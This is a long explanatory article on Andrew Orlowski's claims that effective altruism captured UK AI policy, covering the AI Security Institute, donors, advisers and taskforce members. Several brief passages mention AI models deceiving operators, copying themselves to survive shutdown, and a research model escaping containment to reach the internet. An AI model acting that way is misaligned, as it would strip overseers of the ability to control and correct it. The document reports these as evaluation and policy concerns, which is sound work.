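# Andrew Orlowski on effective altruism, the AI safety lobby and regulatory capture in Whitehall

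## Who is Andrew Orlowski, and what did the British government set up in 2023?

Andrew Orlowski is a British technology journalist who writes a weekly column for *The Daily Telegraph*. He argues that a small, well-funded movement with roots in effective altruism has persuaded British governments to treat science-fiction fears about artificial intelligence as urgent policy. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to find the ways of doing the most good, and part of it prioritises risks from AI. Much of the dispute concerns a public body that the government created as a taskforce in 2023 and now calls the AI Security Institute. Critics of AI safety policy often allege regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve a private interest, usually the regulated industry's, over the public's.

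### Orlowski's career and his evidence to the Lords

The fullest account of Orlowski's career is his own *About Andrew* (Orlowski, 2025), which describes his early work as a software engineer on "mission critical systems" and then an investigative magazine, *Badpress*, that he started in Manchester. In the 1990s he also wrote regularly for the satirical fortnightly *Private Eye*. He helped *The Register*, an irreverent technology news site, grow from a staff of four to more than forty, and covered the industry from San Francisco for seven years, until 2006. His work now also appears in *The Critic* and *UnHerd*, two British outlets for political and cultural comment, and he has written for the libertarian-leaning online magazine *spiked*.

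His subjects have been fairly constant. He claims to have been the first journalist to warn of the power of today's internet platforms, before Google floated in 2004, and the first to criticise the influence of Wikipedia. His research on what he calls "techno-utopian cults" contributed to Adam Curtis's BBC series *All Watched Over by Machines of Loving Grace* (2011), on which he was associate producer. More recently he has looked at "policy experiments by rationalist cults", giving effective altruism and Progress Studies as examples. The rationalists are a loose community that grew up around blogs on reasoning and AI. Progress Studies is a small school of writers who want to speed up science and economic growth. Many of these writers think AI needs less regulation, so the pairing is odd, and it suggests that Orlowski objects to more than predictions of doom.

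He also writes that he gave evidence to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, which sat in 2017 and 2018, and that he was "the only sceptical voice". The transcript, in the committee's *Collated Oral Evidence Volume*, supports a weaker claim.

Orlowski, then executive editor of *The Register*, appeared before the peers on 10 October 2017 with Sarah O'Connor of the *Financial Times* and Rory Cellan-Jones of the BBC. He told them that journalists had been "very complicit in creating a kind of dream world or fantasy world", and that expectations of AI far exceeded anything likely within five or ten years. His technical reason was Moravec's paradox, the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that it is fairly easy to make computers play games at an adult level but extremely hard to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. Orlowski said machine learning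 had done little for robots that must cope with the "dirty data" of the real world, and that he knew of no self-driving truck that could park. He argued that a huge leap in productivity would need a leap in automation, where he saw only slow, steady gains.

His second complaint was about sources. A much-cited Oxford report on job losses took its picture of exponential progress from a 2011 book by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, whose next book cited the Oxford report. Orlowski compared this to "check kiting", the American term for a fraud in which cheques keep circulating though the money is never in the account. He added that "almost everybody has skin in the game", including universities, which want spin-off companies and venture capital. He recommended that research projects have red teams, by which he meant a professional naysayer inside the group who points out everything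 wrong with the project.

The other two witnesses, also journalists, were sceptics too, though less so than Orlowski. Cellan-Jones said that he slightly echoed Orlowski, "although perhaps not in so extreme a way", and thought AI was possibly at the peak of its hype. O'Connor told the committee that companies had relabelled their data analysis as AI because journalists were more likely to open the email. Viscount Ridley, one of the peers, remarked on "the extreme scepticism of you three", while admitting that he exaggerated. Theirs was one session in a long inquiry.

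In 2017, Orlowski disputed forecasts about jobs and productivity, and he was already suspicious of circular citation and experts with vested interests. He said nothing about extinction or effective altruism. UK Parliament's *Academics and journalists give the 'big picture' on AI* lists Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who did much to make AI a matter of human survival, on the panel that sat an hour before Orlowski's. Cellan-Jones raised the subject of extinction, admitting some responsibility for the hype after an interview in which Stephen Hawking had warned that AI might kill everyone.

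### Effective altruism and its donors

Effective altruism took shape in Oxford around 2010. In 2009 the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a tenth of their income to charities that do a great deal of good per pound. The Centre for Effective Altruism followed in 2011. Early causes included mosquito nets and deworming pills, and global health still receives a large share of the movement's money.

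The same habit of comparing benefits led effective altruists to AI. If future people matter as much as living ones, and there could be enormously many of them, then preventing extinction outweighs nearly everything else. Bostrom calculated the benefit in a 2013 paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. (An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects.) Suppose the future could hold 10^16 lives, a figure Bostrom considered conservative. Cutting the probability of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10^-8, then saves 10^-8 × 10^16 = 10^8 lives in expectation. That is a hundred million lives, more than mosquito nets could save. The result depends on giving full weight to people who may never exist and on trusting tiny probabilities that nobody can measure. Some effective altruists reject one or both.

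The arithmetic alone would apply equally to other dangers, such as asteroids. AI became a higher priority after Bostrom argued in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that a machine far more capable than people might pursue aims its makers never intended and resist correction. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord estimated a one in ten chance that such a machine would cause an existential catastrophe within a century, compared with roughly one in a thousand for nuclear war. Ord said these were rough personal estimates, but anyone who accepted them would have a reason to work on AI before anything else.

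Most of the money has come from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. They give mainly through the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was briefly a second large donor. His Future Fund opened in February 2022 with plans to give away at least $100 million within the year, much of it for long-term risks such as AI. FTX collapsed that November, the fund's staff resigned, and a New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud on 2 November 2023, which happened to be the second day of the British government's AI Safety Summit.

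### From taskforce to institute

The British government had expressed concern about very advanced AI before it set up the taskforce. In September 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released, Boris Johnson's government published a National AI Strategy, a ten-year plan that dealt mostly with investment, skills and the use of AI in industry. One passage committed the government to taking seriously the long-term risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI) whose aims differ from people's. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual work.

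Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and his technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, announced the taskforce in April 2023 with £100 million of public money. It was first called the Foundation Model Taskforce, after the large general-purpose models that underlie systems such as ChatGPT. In June Sunak appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor and entrepreneur, as chair. By September it was called the Frontier AI Taskforce. "Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

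Sunak then hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that acknowledged a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The same week, the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. Hogarth remained chair, and the taskforce's researchers became the institute's first staff.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the institute's founding document, shows that only the taskforce's safety work became a lasting institution. The taskforce's other jobs, finding new uses for AI in public services and strengthening Britain's own AI capabilities, stayed in the department. The department nevertheless cited the whole £100 million when it claimed that Britain was spending more on AI safety than any other country.

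Donelan's foreword to the document contains a line that could have come from one of Orlowski's columns. After conceding that the existence of some of the risks was "contentious and polarising", Donelan quoted the mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing at Bletchley: "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously." The foreword goes on to promise that the institute will move the discussion away from speculation and towards experiment. Its first programme of tests had four parts:

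- misuse, such as help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons;
- effects on society, including biased outputs, discrimination and harm to democracy;
- the strength of the safeguards that companies build into their models;
- loss of control, including models that deceive their operators or copy themselves.

The second name change came under Labour. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

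When the institute was renamed, Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* reported that it would give up its focus on "bias, free speech and the risks of AI" in favour of cybersecurity and crime. The report was wrong about the risks of AI, or at least that change did not last. The AI Security Institute's research areas now include alignment (whether AI systems behave as intended), control (how to oversee systems that do not) and autonomy, which covers models that copy themselves or evade attempts to restrain them. It also studies how AI might influence people's views. The institute has dropped bias and discrimination from the list but kept loss of control, which is nearly the reverse of a retreat from the more speculative dangers.

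### What the institute does, and what it cannot do

The institute's main work is testing new AI models, which AI companies let its staff use before release. The staff try to find out what the models could do if they were misused or left unsupervised. Cavanaugh and Singer (2026), in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy*, compare this to crash-testing a car. They note that in 2026 the institute was the only body outside the United States to get early access to Anthropic's Mythos models. The institute has more than 100 technical staff and gives grants to outside researchers. It also publishes Inspect, a free software framework for testing models, which institutes in several other countries use.

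In 2023 the department said the institute would not be a regulator, certify any system as safe, or take responsibility for decisions to release one. That is still the position. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* reported that Labour at first planned an AI bill that would have made the institute an arm's-length body, which is a public body at some distance from ministers. No such law has followed. In October 2025 a peer asked whether the institute would gain binding powers. Baroness Lloyd of Effra replied for the government that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) page.

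MPs have since pressed for more. *Guardrails for growth*, published by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, found that Britain has no legislative framework for frontier AI. It listed ten gaps, including no statutory power to obtain models for testing and no power to restrict or halt their deployment.

The first of those gaps had already caused trouble. In September 2026 the White House asked the leading American companies to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, access came back after 17 days, but the institute could have done nothing to compel it. On 12 October the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) confirmed that tests of the latest models were under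 way. (The same announcement mentions a Prime Minister's AI Taskforce, which is a separate and newer body from the taskforce of 2023.)

The institute's current place in Whitehall is unclear. It still describes itself as part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which the government abolished in 2026. The official notice, *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*, divides the old department's responsibilities between the business department, the culture department and the Cabinet Office, but does not assign the institute to any of them.

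Funding has been steadier. In 2023 the Sunak government promised to maintain the taskforce's 2024–25 funding level each year for the rest of the decade, as long as the need lasted. The institute now puts its budget at £66 million a year. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million, a little under two years' funding at that rate.

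Ministers do listen to the institute. On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, Prime Minister since July, read to a parliamentary committee from a letter that the institute had sent the day before. The institute wrote that AI companies now use AI to build their next models, and that there is evidence that this is speeding up development, according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The institute also warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations", as The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported. Burnham told the committee that he wanted an international agreement on AI through the G20 in 2027.

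## What does Orlowski argue, and does his view of the technology hold?

On 3 December, within three days of the committee hearing, Orlowski replied to Burnham in spiked's *Andy the NPC is clueless about AI* (2026). (An NPC, or non-player character, is a video game figure who can only follow a script.) He quoted his own words from 2023, and his argument has changed little since then.

Orlowski first set out his argument in two *spiked* columns at the end of 2023. On 26 November, just after OpenAI's board had dismissed and then reinstated its chief executive, he asked in *Sam Altman and the cult of effective altruism* how the movement had become so influential. A month later, he turned to Westminster in *Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI?* (Orlowski, 2023).

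### The argument in five steps

Taken together, the columns make this argument:

1. AGI does not exist and may never exist, and today's AI is too unreliable to endanger humanity.
2. Billionaires' donations made a fringe belief in killer machines respectable.
3. Advisers who held that belief, some of them funded by the same donors, carried it into government.
4. In policy circles the belief confers status and doubt can end a career, so few people object.
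5. Governments therefore make policy about a fiction and neglect ordinary problems.

Orlowski's argument depends mostly on step 1, which he needs to turn his history of the belief into a case against it. Steps 2 to 4 explain how the belief spread, but true beliefs also spread through rich backers, well-placed advisers and social pressure. If advanced AI is dangerous, those steps describe how a warning reached ministers.

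In November 2023 he supported it by calling ChatGPT "dysfunctional" and saying there was no chance that such a product threatens humanity. In December he added that chatbots regularly invent facts, and cited Stanford research in which GPT-4 was wrong 59 per cent of the time in real clinical situations and gave potentially lethal advice 7 per cent of the time. He also mocked Katherine Fletcher, a Conservative MP who had wondered aloud whether a self-preserving algorithm might one day kill every cow on the planet. He said the machine she imagined could find new ways to copy itself but could not survive being unplugged.

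The joke contains a serious objection. Safety advocates answer that a system whose aims differ from its makers' would have a reason to prevent people from switching it off, and that if it had already copied itself to other computers, it would survive the shutdown of the first. Experiments can test whether any system could do this, and the AI Security Institute runs them.

Orlowski names Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried as funders, and cites the author Nirit Weiss-Blatt's figure of about $500 million for the money behind the policy interest in AI. He argues that the donations bought respectability through institutions such as Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. He also claims that effective altruism has funded dozens of political advisers in the US Senate, the British government and the Labour Party.

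The fourth step produced his best-known phrase, "QAnon for posh people". QAnon is an American conspiracy theory whose followers expect mass arrests of paedophile politicians. Orlowski thinks members of both QAnon and the AI safety lobby compete to imagine wilder disasters, and that the most confident gain the most standing. But he says people in power laugh at QAnon and defer to the AI safety lobby. His evidence for the career penalty is one unnamed Whitehall insider, who told him that anyone who questions the dominant view can say goodbye to a job in Westminster. That may be true, but one anonymous remark cannot show how common the pressure is.

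The neglected problems in step 5 are potholes, NHS waiting lists and a shortage of domestic electricity. Orlowski's case is weak if he means money, since the NHS spends more in a day than the institute does in a year, but stronger if he means ministers' attention. Some people who want more AI regulation make a similar complaint. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit, objects in its September 2025 *Position Paper* that AGI gets "outsized attention" while existing models already need governing. But AlgorithmWatch takes long-term risks seriously and just doesn't want AGI to be the sole focus, whereas Orlowski thinks there is nothing there to govern.

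### Whom he accuses, and of what

In the 2023 columns, Orlowski targets the White House, Whitehall, the Commons Science and Technology Committee, the Bletchley summit and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a new research funder whose chair, Matthew Clifford, advised Sunak. He mentions neither the Frontier AI Taskforce nor the AI Safety Institute, although the government had launched the institute only weeks earlier. Anyone who wants to apply his charge to those two bodies needs separate evidence.

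Orlowski claims that "the weirdos have captured Westminster". This is ideological capture, in which officials adopt a group's view of the world without an industry buying or pressuring them. Money matters a great deal in his account, but it comes from philanthropists and works by changing what officials believe.

Neither column includes the other common accusation, that talk of extinction gives the leading AI companies a regulatory moat (rules whose cost keeps new competitors out). The November column contains some evidence against it. It opens with an account of how a board of effective altruism enthusiasts sacked the chief executive of the most prominent AI company and had the power to close the company if it strayed from the movement's principles. A company that wanted to use the movement's ideas to keep competitors out would be unlikely to give such a board those powers.

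He does quote a passage that could support the moat argument. Laurie Clarke of *Politico* had reported that existential risk rose up the British agenda because of sympathetic advisers and Sunak's close contact with the heads of AI companies, which had long-standing ties to the movement. Orlowski uses this to argue that effective altruists hijacked the summit, but he does not ask what the companies stood to gain.

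His later columns focus more on the companies but don't make that argument. In January 2026 he accused OpenAI's executives of fishing for government bailouts, which is a commercial motive but a different favour from protection against rivals. The next month, *The cult that wants to give human rights to robots* (Orlowski, 2026) criticised Anthropic's beliefs, attacking the "Claude Constitution", the company's statement of the values it wants its AI to have, as a product of the effective altruism agenda.

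### The TESCREAL label

For the believers as a group, Orlowski borrowed the name TESCREAL from the philosopher Émile P. Torres and the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru. He called it clumsy but used it anyway. The letters stand for seven movements or beliefs, which Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, explains roughly as follows:

- transhumanism: people should use technology to enhance themselves, for example to live indefinitely;
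- extropianism: people should settle space and create, or become, many kinds of "posthuman" mind;
- singularitarianism: people will create a superhuman intelligence in the medium term;
- cosmism: nearly the same as extropianism;
- rationalism: the community that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky founded;
- effective altruism;
- longtermism: the effect of our actions on the long-term future is among the most important considerations in ethics.

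Brennan thinks the label is useful up to a point. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely, because nobody knows how to build an AGI that would not wipe out humanity. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen thinks people who delay AI are to blame for deaths it could have prevented. Yet both assume that human minds are not unique and that AI will do much to shape the future. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would seem much alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections and free speech.

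Sharing some assumptions doesn't commit people to the same creed. Plenty of effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to colonise the stars, and Brennan objects that Torres writes as if anyone who held one of the seven TESCREAL beliefs held them all. Yudkowsky and Andreessen want opposite laws, so if "TESCREALists" had captured Westminster, we couldn't predict from that whether Britain would ban large AI models or subsidise them.

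Orlowski partly anticipates the point. He separates an accelerationist camp from a worried one, and argues that both are certain a god-like AGI will arrive sooner or later. He overstates the confidence of many of them, who argue in probabilities. But his narrower observation still holds despite Brennan's criticism: the two camps share an expectation outsiders may doubt.

He also accuses effective altruists of indifference to present suffering. Brennan replies that large funders such as Open Philanthropy divide their money between helping people now and protecting future generations. On this account the disagreement is really about facts, because whether people worry about AI depends on whether they expect it to cause extinction within 30 years. Brennan concedes that people in these movements struggle to say where they stop following a strange argument and why, which could reasonably make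 an outsider uneasy about giving them power.

Torres is an awkward ally for Orlowski. Torres thinks a global catastrophe is almost certain if technology keeps developing at its current rate, and supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. Orlowski can use Torres's description of the believers without accepting the rest, but Torres's views don't support step 1.

### Burnham, Narayan and the charge of panic

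In 2023 Orlowski described fear of AI as a fashion among policy elites. By December 2026, he wrote, it had become Britain's default policy, and panic was the "only politically correct opinion" on the subject.

Ministers' warnings about AI had given Orlowski material. On 30 November Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, where the chairs of the Commons select committees question the Prime Minister. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) quoted him as saying that the world was "approaching a dangerous tipping point" as AI moved towards systems that could build themselves without human control, a process engineers call recursive self-improvement. Two days later the press reported that Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, was worried that the technology could lead to human extinction (Lynch, 2026, *AI minister says he’s worried about risk of human extinction*).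 In radio interviews Narayan also suggested that people might open a second bank account, as he had, in case AI helped criminals break into financial systems, according to a Taiwanese report, *英國人工智慧部長憂AI致人類滅絕 建議民眾開兩個帳戶防駭* (蕃新聞, 2026).

Ministers were already talking this way in 2023. Orlowski reported that year on Sunak's statement in the autumn that AGI could create threats on the scale of pandemics and nuclear war. The alarm has continued through a change of government, which gives Orlowski some grounds for calling it Britain's default position. His claim that only panic is allowed is much harder to defend. In Politics Home's *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (1 October 2026), Narayan called for a middle ground between "boomerism" and "doomerism", and he was still in his post two months later. Burnham told the committee that he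 did not want to alarm anybody, and spoke at some length about the gains he expected in health research and productivity.

The institute's letter to Burnham was also more cautious than either man. According to the transcript that Byrne published, the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), wrote in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* that it was "highly uncertain" how far AI would go in building better AI. They used the same two words when they wrote that capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control them. Burnham read both passages aloud, including these qualifications, but his office sent the press a quotation that presented the approach of the tipping point as fact. This is a small example of Orlowski's complaint that a speculative danger is treated as more certain as it moves up through government.

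Orlowski has another objection to the phrase "tipping point". He thinks it has migrated from climate campaigning, where activists used it to justify emergency action and to push policies into law without proper scrutiny. Burnham's announcements do not fit that pattern so far. He set up a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and proposed four principles for the G20 to discuss:

- people must be able to tell when AI is going wrong, and step in;
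- developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks;
- AI should serve good purposes, and developers should keep it out of the hands of bad actors.

The only legislation the government mentions is a cyber security bill for essential services, which must pass through Parliament like any other. Britain still has no law on frontier AI. The comparison with climate policy works better for diplomacy, where Orlowski foresees an international bureaucracy like the one around the UN climate talks. He mocks Burnham's phrase "global guardrails" as a sign of the self-importance of a post-imperial governing class, although Burnham credited the word "guardrails" to President Trump.

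Orlowski calls Prime Minister Burnham impressionable, and Burnham admitted that he had needed persuading to put an AI minister in the cabinet. But he credited the institute, other leaders and the heads of AI companies with persuading him. He had spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind two days before the hearing, and told MPs that even people in the companies were becoming worried. This is closer to the second of Clarke's two routes from 2023 than to donors paying for advisers.

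The fear has also spread across social classes. Orlowski notes that Sarah Vine, a *Daily Mail* columnist, derided Prime Minister Burnham for doing too little and warned that people would soon have little or no say over what AI does. "QAnon for posh people" no longer describes the believers very well now that such views appear in a mass-market newspaper.

Some of what Burnham discussed had already happened. A cyberattack had hit the Department for Work and Pensions the week before. The government thought its speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI tools, but the investigation was not finished. Burnham added that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. That figure counts reports, so some of the rise could come from greater alertness. Even so, defending a benefits system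 against hackers is an ordinary problem of the kind Orlowski wants governments to deal with. As recently as September, Narayan himself was saying that countries should "harden and build defenses" (Ahmed, 2026, *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to 'harden and build defenses'*).

### Is the technology dysfunctional?

Between 2023 and 2026 Orlowski wrote repeatedly for spiked about AI's faults, in articles such as *Why 'artificial intelligence' keeps getting dumber* and *Grok's Hitler hallucinations expose the stupidity of AI*. He made his fullest case on 2 January 2026 in *2026 will be the year the AI bubble bursts* (Orlowski, 2026), where he predicted that the bubble would "almost certainly" burst that year.

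For financial evidence, he pointed to circular deals between technology companies and to the economist Jason Furman's finding that AI accounted for almost all US growth in the first half of 2025. The rest of his evidence was about AI's performance. West Midlands Police had used AI on a report that cited crowd trouble at football matches that never took place. The consultancy Deloitte had refunded the Australian government for a report full of AI-generated errors. In an IBM survey of 2,000 businesses, three out of four AI projects had failed, and in a Carnegie Mellon study AI agents had failed 65 to 70 per cent of office tasks. He also wrote that OpenAI's GPT-5 still could not do basic arithmetic.

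With under four weeks of the year left, the bubble has not burst. Anthropic floated on the stock market on 19 November in the largest public offering on record, and the chipmaker Nvidia has just reported quarterly revenue double that of a year earlier. Orlowski was not alone in forecasting a crash. *Nine AI predictions for 2026* (2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, called one "if not guaranteed, then highly likely", but also said the technology had leapt forward in 2025. A crash would show that investors had paid too much, as they did for internet companies in 2000, not that the product does not work. So whether the forecast came true is weak evidence about his view of the technology.

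AI's current abilities are a much bigger problem for him, because they show that these systems are not dysfunctional. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859. A computer checked every step. AI has settled several other famous problems in mathematics this year. On 1 December, two days before Orlowski's latest column, the AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network, without human help, in every run they completed. An earlier OpenAI model had never succeeded. The test was easier than a real attack would be, because nobody was defending the network and a set-up error gave the models extra access at the start.

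His warnings about careless use of AI in courts, police forces and consultancies are still reasonable. Success is easy to check in mathematics and hacking, because a proof checker rejects a bad proof and a failed break-in gives the attacker no access. Nobody had checked the police report in that way, and a system that can prove a great theorem may still invent a football match. His 2017 comments to the Lords about robots also remain reasonable, because Moravec's paradox concerns perception and movement, which neither result involved. The survey figures hold up less well, since they describe systems from 2025 or earlier.

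The results also do not show that AI will escape human control. That would require a system able to resist people, a tendency for it to act against their wishes, and operators who failed to notice or stop it. The proofs and the break-ins are evidence only of ability, and in both cases the systems were doing what people had asked. A recent episode at OpenAI provides a little evidence about operators. The company paused training of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026 after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The containment failed but the company then stepped in, so the episode gives some support to both sides. The institute told Burnham that there is no reliable proof that current safety methods will work on more powerful systems, The Straits Times reported, but this is not a prediction of disaster.

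AGI may still not exist, and no result can disprove the claim that it "may never exist". But Orlowski put the existential risk at nil because the product did not work. That reason no longer holds, so he would need another. He hints at one in the January column, where he attributes faith in AI to anthropomorphism and calls its intelligence an illusion. He may be right about how people talk to chatbots, but a program that breaks into a network causes the network's owner the same problem whether or not it deserves to be called intelligent.

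## Did people linked to effective altruism shape the taskforce and the institute?

Orlowski's claim about who influenced the government doesn't depend on his being right about the technology. His source on the Bletchley summit was Laurie Clarke's 2023 *Politico* article, *How Silicon Valley Doomers are Shaping Rishi Sunak's AI Plans*. Orlowski wrote that effective altruists had been able to "hijack" the summit, but the passage he quoted is milder. In it, Clarke wrote that sympathetic advisers and Sunak's contacts in the AI laboratories had "helped push" existential risk up the agenda. An adviser can sympathise with a movement's concerns without belonging to it or taking its money.

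Other critics cite the same article. The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of large technology companies, cites it in arguing that existential risk often got more attention than AI's present harms in 2023. The Citizens, a British journalistic non-profit, links to it in an investigation of the taskforce. Counting critics therefore overstates the independent evidence. Orlowski made a similar point to the Lords in 2017 about forecasts of job losses.

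### Did donors pay for political advisers?

Orlowski claims that effective altruism has funded dozens of political advisers across the US Senate, the British government and the Labour Party. The American part is mostly right, though "dozens" is too many for the Senate alone. *Politico*'s *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) found that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that Open Philanthropy effectively created in 2022. Four senators had a Horizon fellow, and three of those senators were the majority leader's chief lieutenants on AI legislation. The fourth senator's fellow had come straight from OpenAI.

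Open Philanthropy and Horizon defended it as ordinary policy work. American law allows non-profits to pay such salaries, and other bodies, including the American Association for the Advancement of Science, also fund fellows in Congress. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said that it does not screen applicants for belief in long-term risks. But in a document from August 2022, Open Philanthropy had said the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also valued "ideological diversity". Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog, objected that fellows should not work on issues where their funder has policy interests, an objection that disclosing the funding does not address.

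The public evidence about the Labour Party concerns only one adviser. Tiratelli (2023), in *Effective Altruism Is Infiltrating UK Politics and It's Time We Woke Up*, reported that a new group, Labour for the Long Term, had given £30,000 for a policy adviser to Wes Streeting, then shadow health secretary. The group denied any alignment with longtermism or effective altruism, and would say only that its donors were Labour supporters giving in a personal capacity.

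For the British government, nobody seems to have produced a list like *Politico*'s. What Tiratelli found was money close to government:

- Moskovitz, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and other enthusiasts had given £242,000 to a parliamentary group on future generations.
- The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank that two former civil servants set up, received over £2 million a year, a substantial part of it from Tallinn and the American author Sam Harris.
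- A civil servant on a career break ran a mentoring service for colleagues with funding from the Centre for Effective Altruism.

All of this could affect opinion in Whitehall. A Cabinet Office source told Tiratelli of a "revolving door" between the civil service and the movement's research centres. But this does not show that donors were paying dozens of government advisers, which is what Orlowski alleged.

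Orlowski wrote that Bankman-Fried had donated over $190 million, which is plausible as a total for every cause. The Future Fund alone had announced about $160 million in commitments by September 2022, though it had not paid all of them when FTX collapsed. The collapse came five months before Sunak announced the taskforce, so Bankman-Fried's money could have influenced it only through people and institutions he had already supported. Orlowski also cited an estimate that donors aligned with the movement had $46 billion available. That estimate dates from 2021 and included the fortunes of FTX's founders, which they had lost by the time he repeated it.

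The same column reports that Holden Karnofsky, the co-founder of Open Philanthropy, married "Daniel Amodei". His wife is Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, and Orlowski had the name right by February 2026. *Politico* also reported that Moskovitz had invested early in Anthropic and that an Open Philanthropy officer, Luke Muehlhauser, sat on Anthropic's four-member board. Moskovitz said any returns would go back into philanthropy. These ties between a funder and a company are close, but none involves a British official.

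Safety advocates seem not to have answered Orlowski by name, but they have replied to *Politico* and to critics such as David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, who made a similar charge in 2025. An Open Philanthropy spokesperson told *Fortune* (2025) that AI has enormous potential but also poses unprecedented risks, "a view shared by leaders across the political spectrum", and that the organisation supports nonpartisan work to manage those risks.

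### Who sat on the taskforce?

The Citizens looked into the backgrounds of the taskforce's members shortly before the Bletchley summit. *Byline Times* published the findings in October 2023 as *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce*. The Citizens examined four people and alleged that members had conflicts of interest with large technology companies and that several were adherents of effective altruism. The table adds Hogarth, the chair, and lists ties to technology companies separately from ties to effective altruism.

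| Person | Role in 2023 | Known ties to effective altruism | Known ties to AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | Advisory board | Former adviser to Open Philanthropy; public supporter of the movement | Worked at OpenAI until 2021 |
| David Krueger | Expert researcher | About $2.3 million in grants; mentor for 80,000 Hours, the movement's careers service | None alleged |
| Yoshua Bengio | Advisory board | None personally; his institute, Mila, had a $2.4 million Open Philanthropy grant | Google gave Mila $10 million from 2016 to 2022 |
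| Matthew Clifford | Vice-chair of the advisory board | None alleged | DeepMind's founders invested in his company |
| Ian Hogarth | Chair | None alleged | Held shares in Anthropic and other AI companies |

Christiano is the clearest case. In 2017, when Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, he worked for OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy and lived with Karnofsky, its executive director. By 2023 Karnofsky was advising the Alignment Research Center, an organisation Christiano ran that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Christiano advised the taskforce, a public body, while the center was one of its partners. That would have been a conflict of interest regardless of his views on the risk of extinction.

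The case against Krueger is partly overstated. Byline Times says he "personally received" the $2.3 million, but The Citizens, who list the grants behind that figure, say only that he received funding. The largest grants were $1 million from Open Philanthropy and $880,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Research grants of this size usually go through a university and pay for students and computers. The grants show that donors linked to the movement supported his work heavily, but not whether the money influenced his opinions or the donors picked a researcher who already agreed with them.

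Bengio shared the concern but did not belong to the movement. He won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on neural networks, and his link to Open Philanthropy is a grant that Krueger, his former student, helped to obtain. The grant does not make him an effective altruist, just as the $10 million from Google, a sum several times larger, does not make him a representative of Google.

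The advisory board had seven members, and The Citizens discussed three of them. UKTN's *Government AI taskforce appoints new members and rebrands* (2023) reported that Anne Keast-Butler, the director of the intelligence agency GCHQ, was appointed alongside Bengio. The other members The Citizens did not discuss were the deputy national security adviser, the government's chief scientific adviser for national security, and a senior doctor. So the board had three security officials and one known effective altruist.

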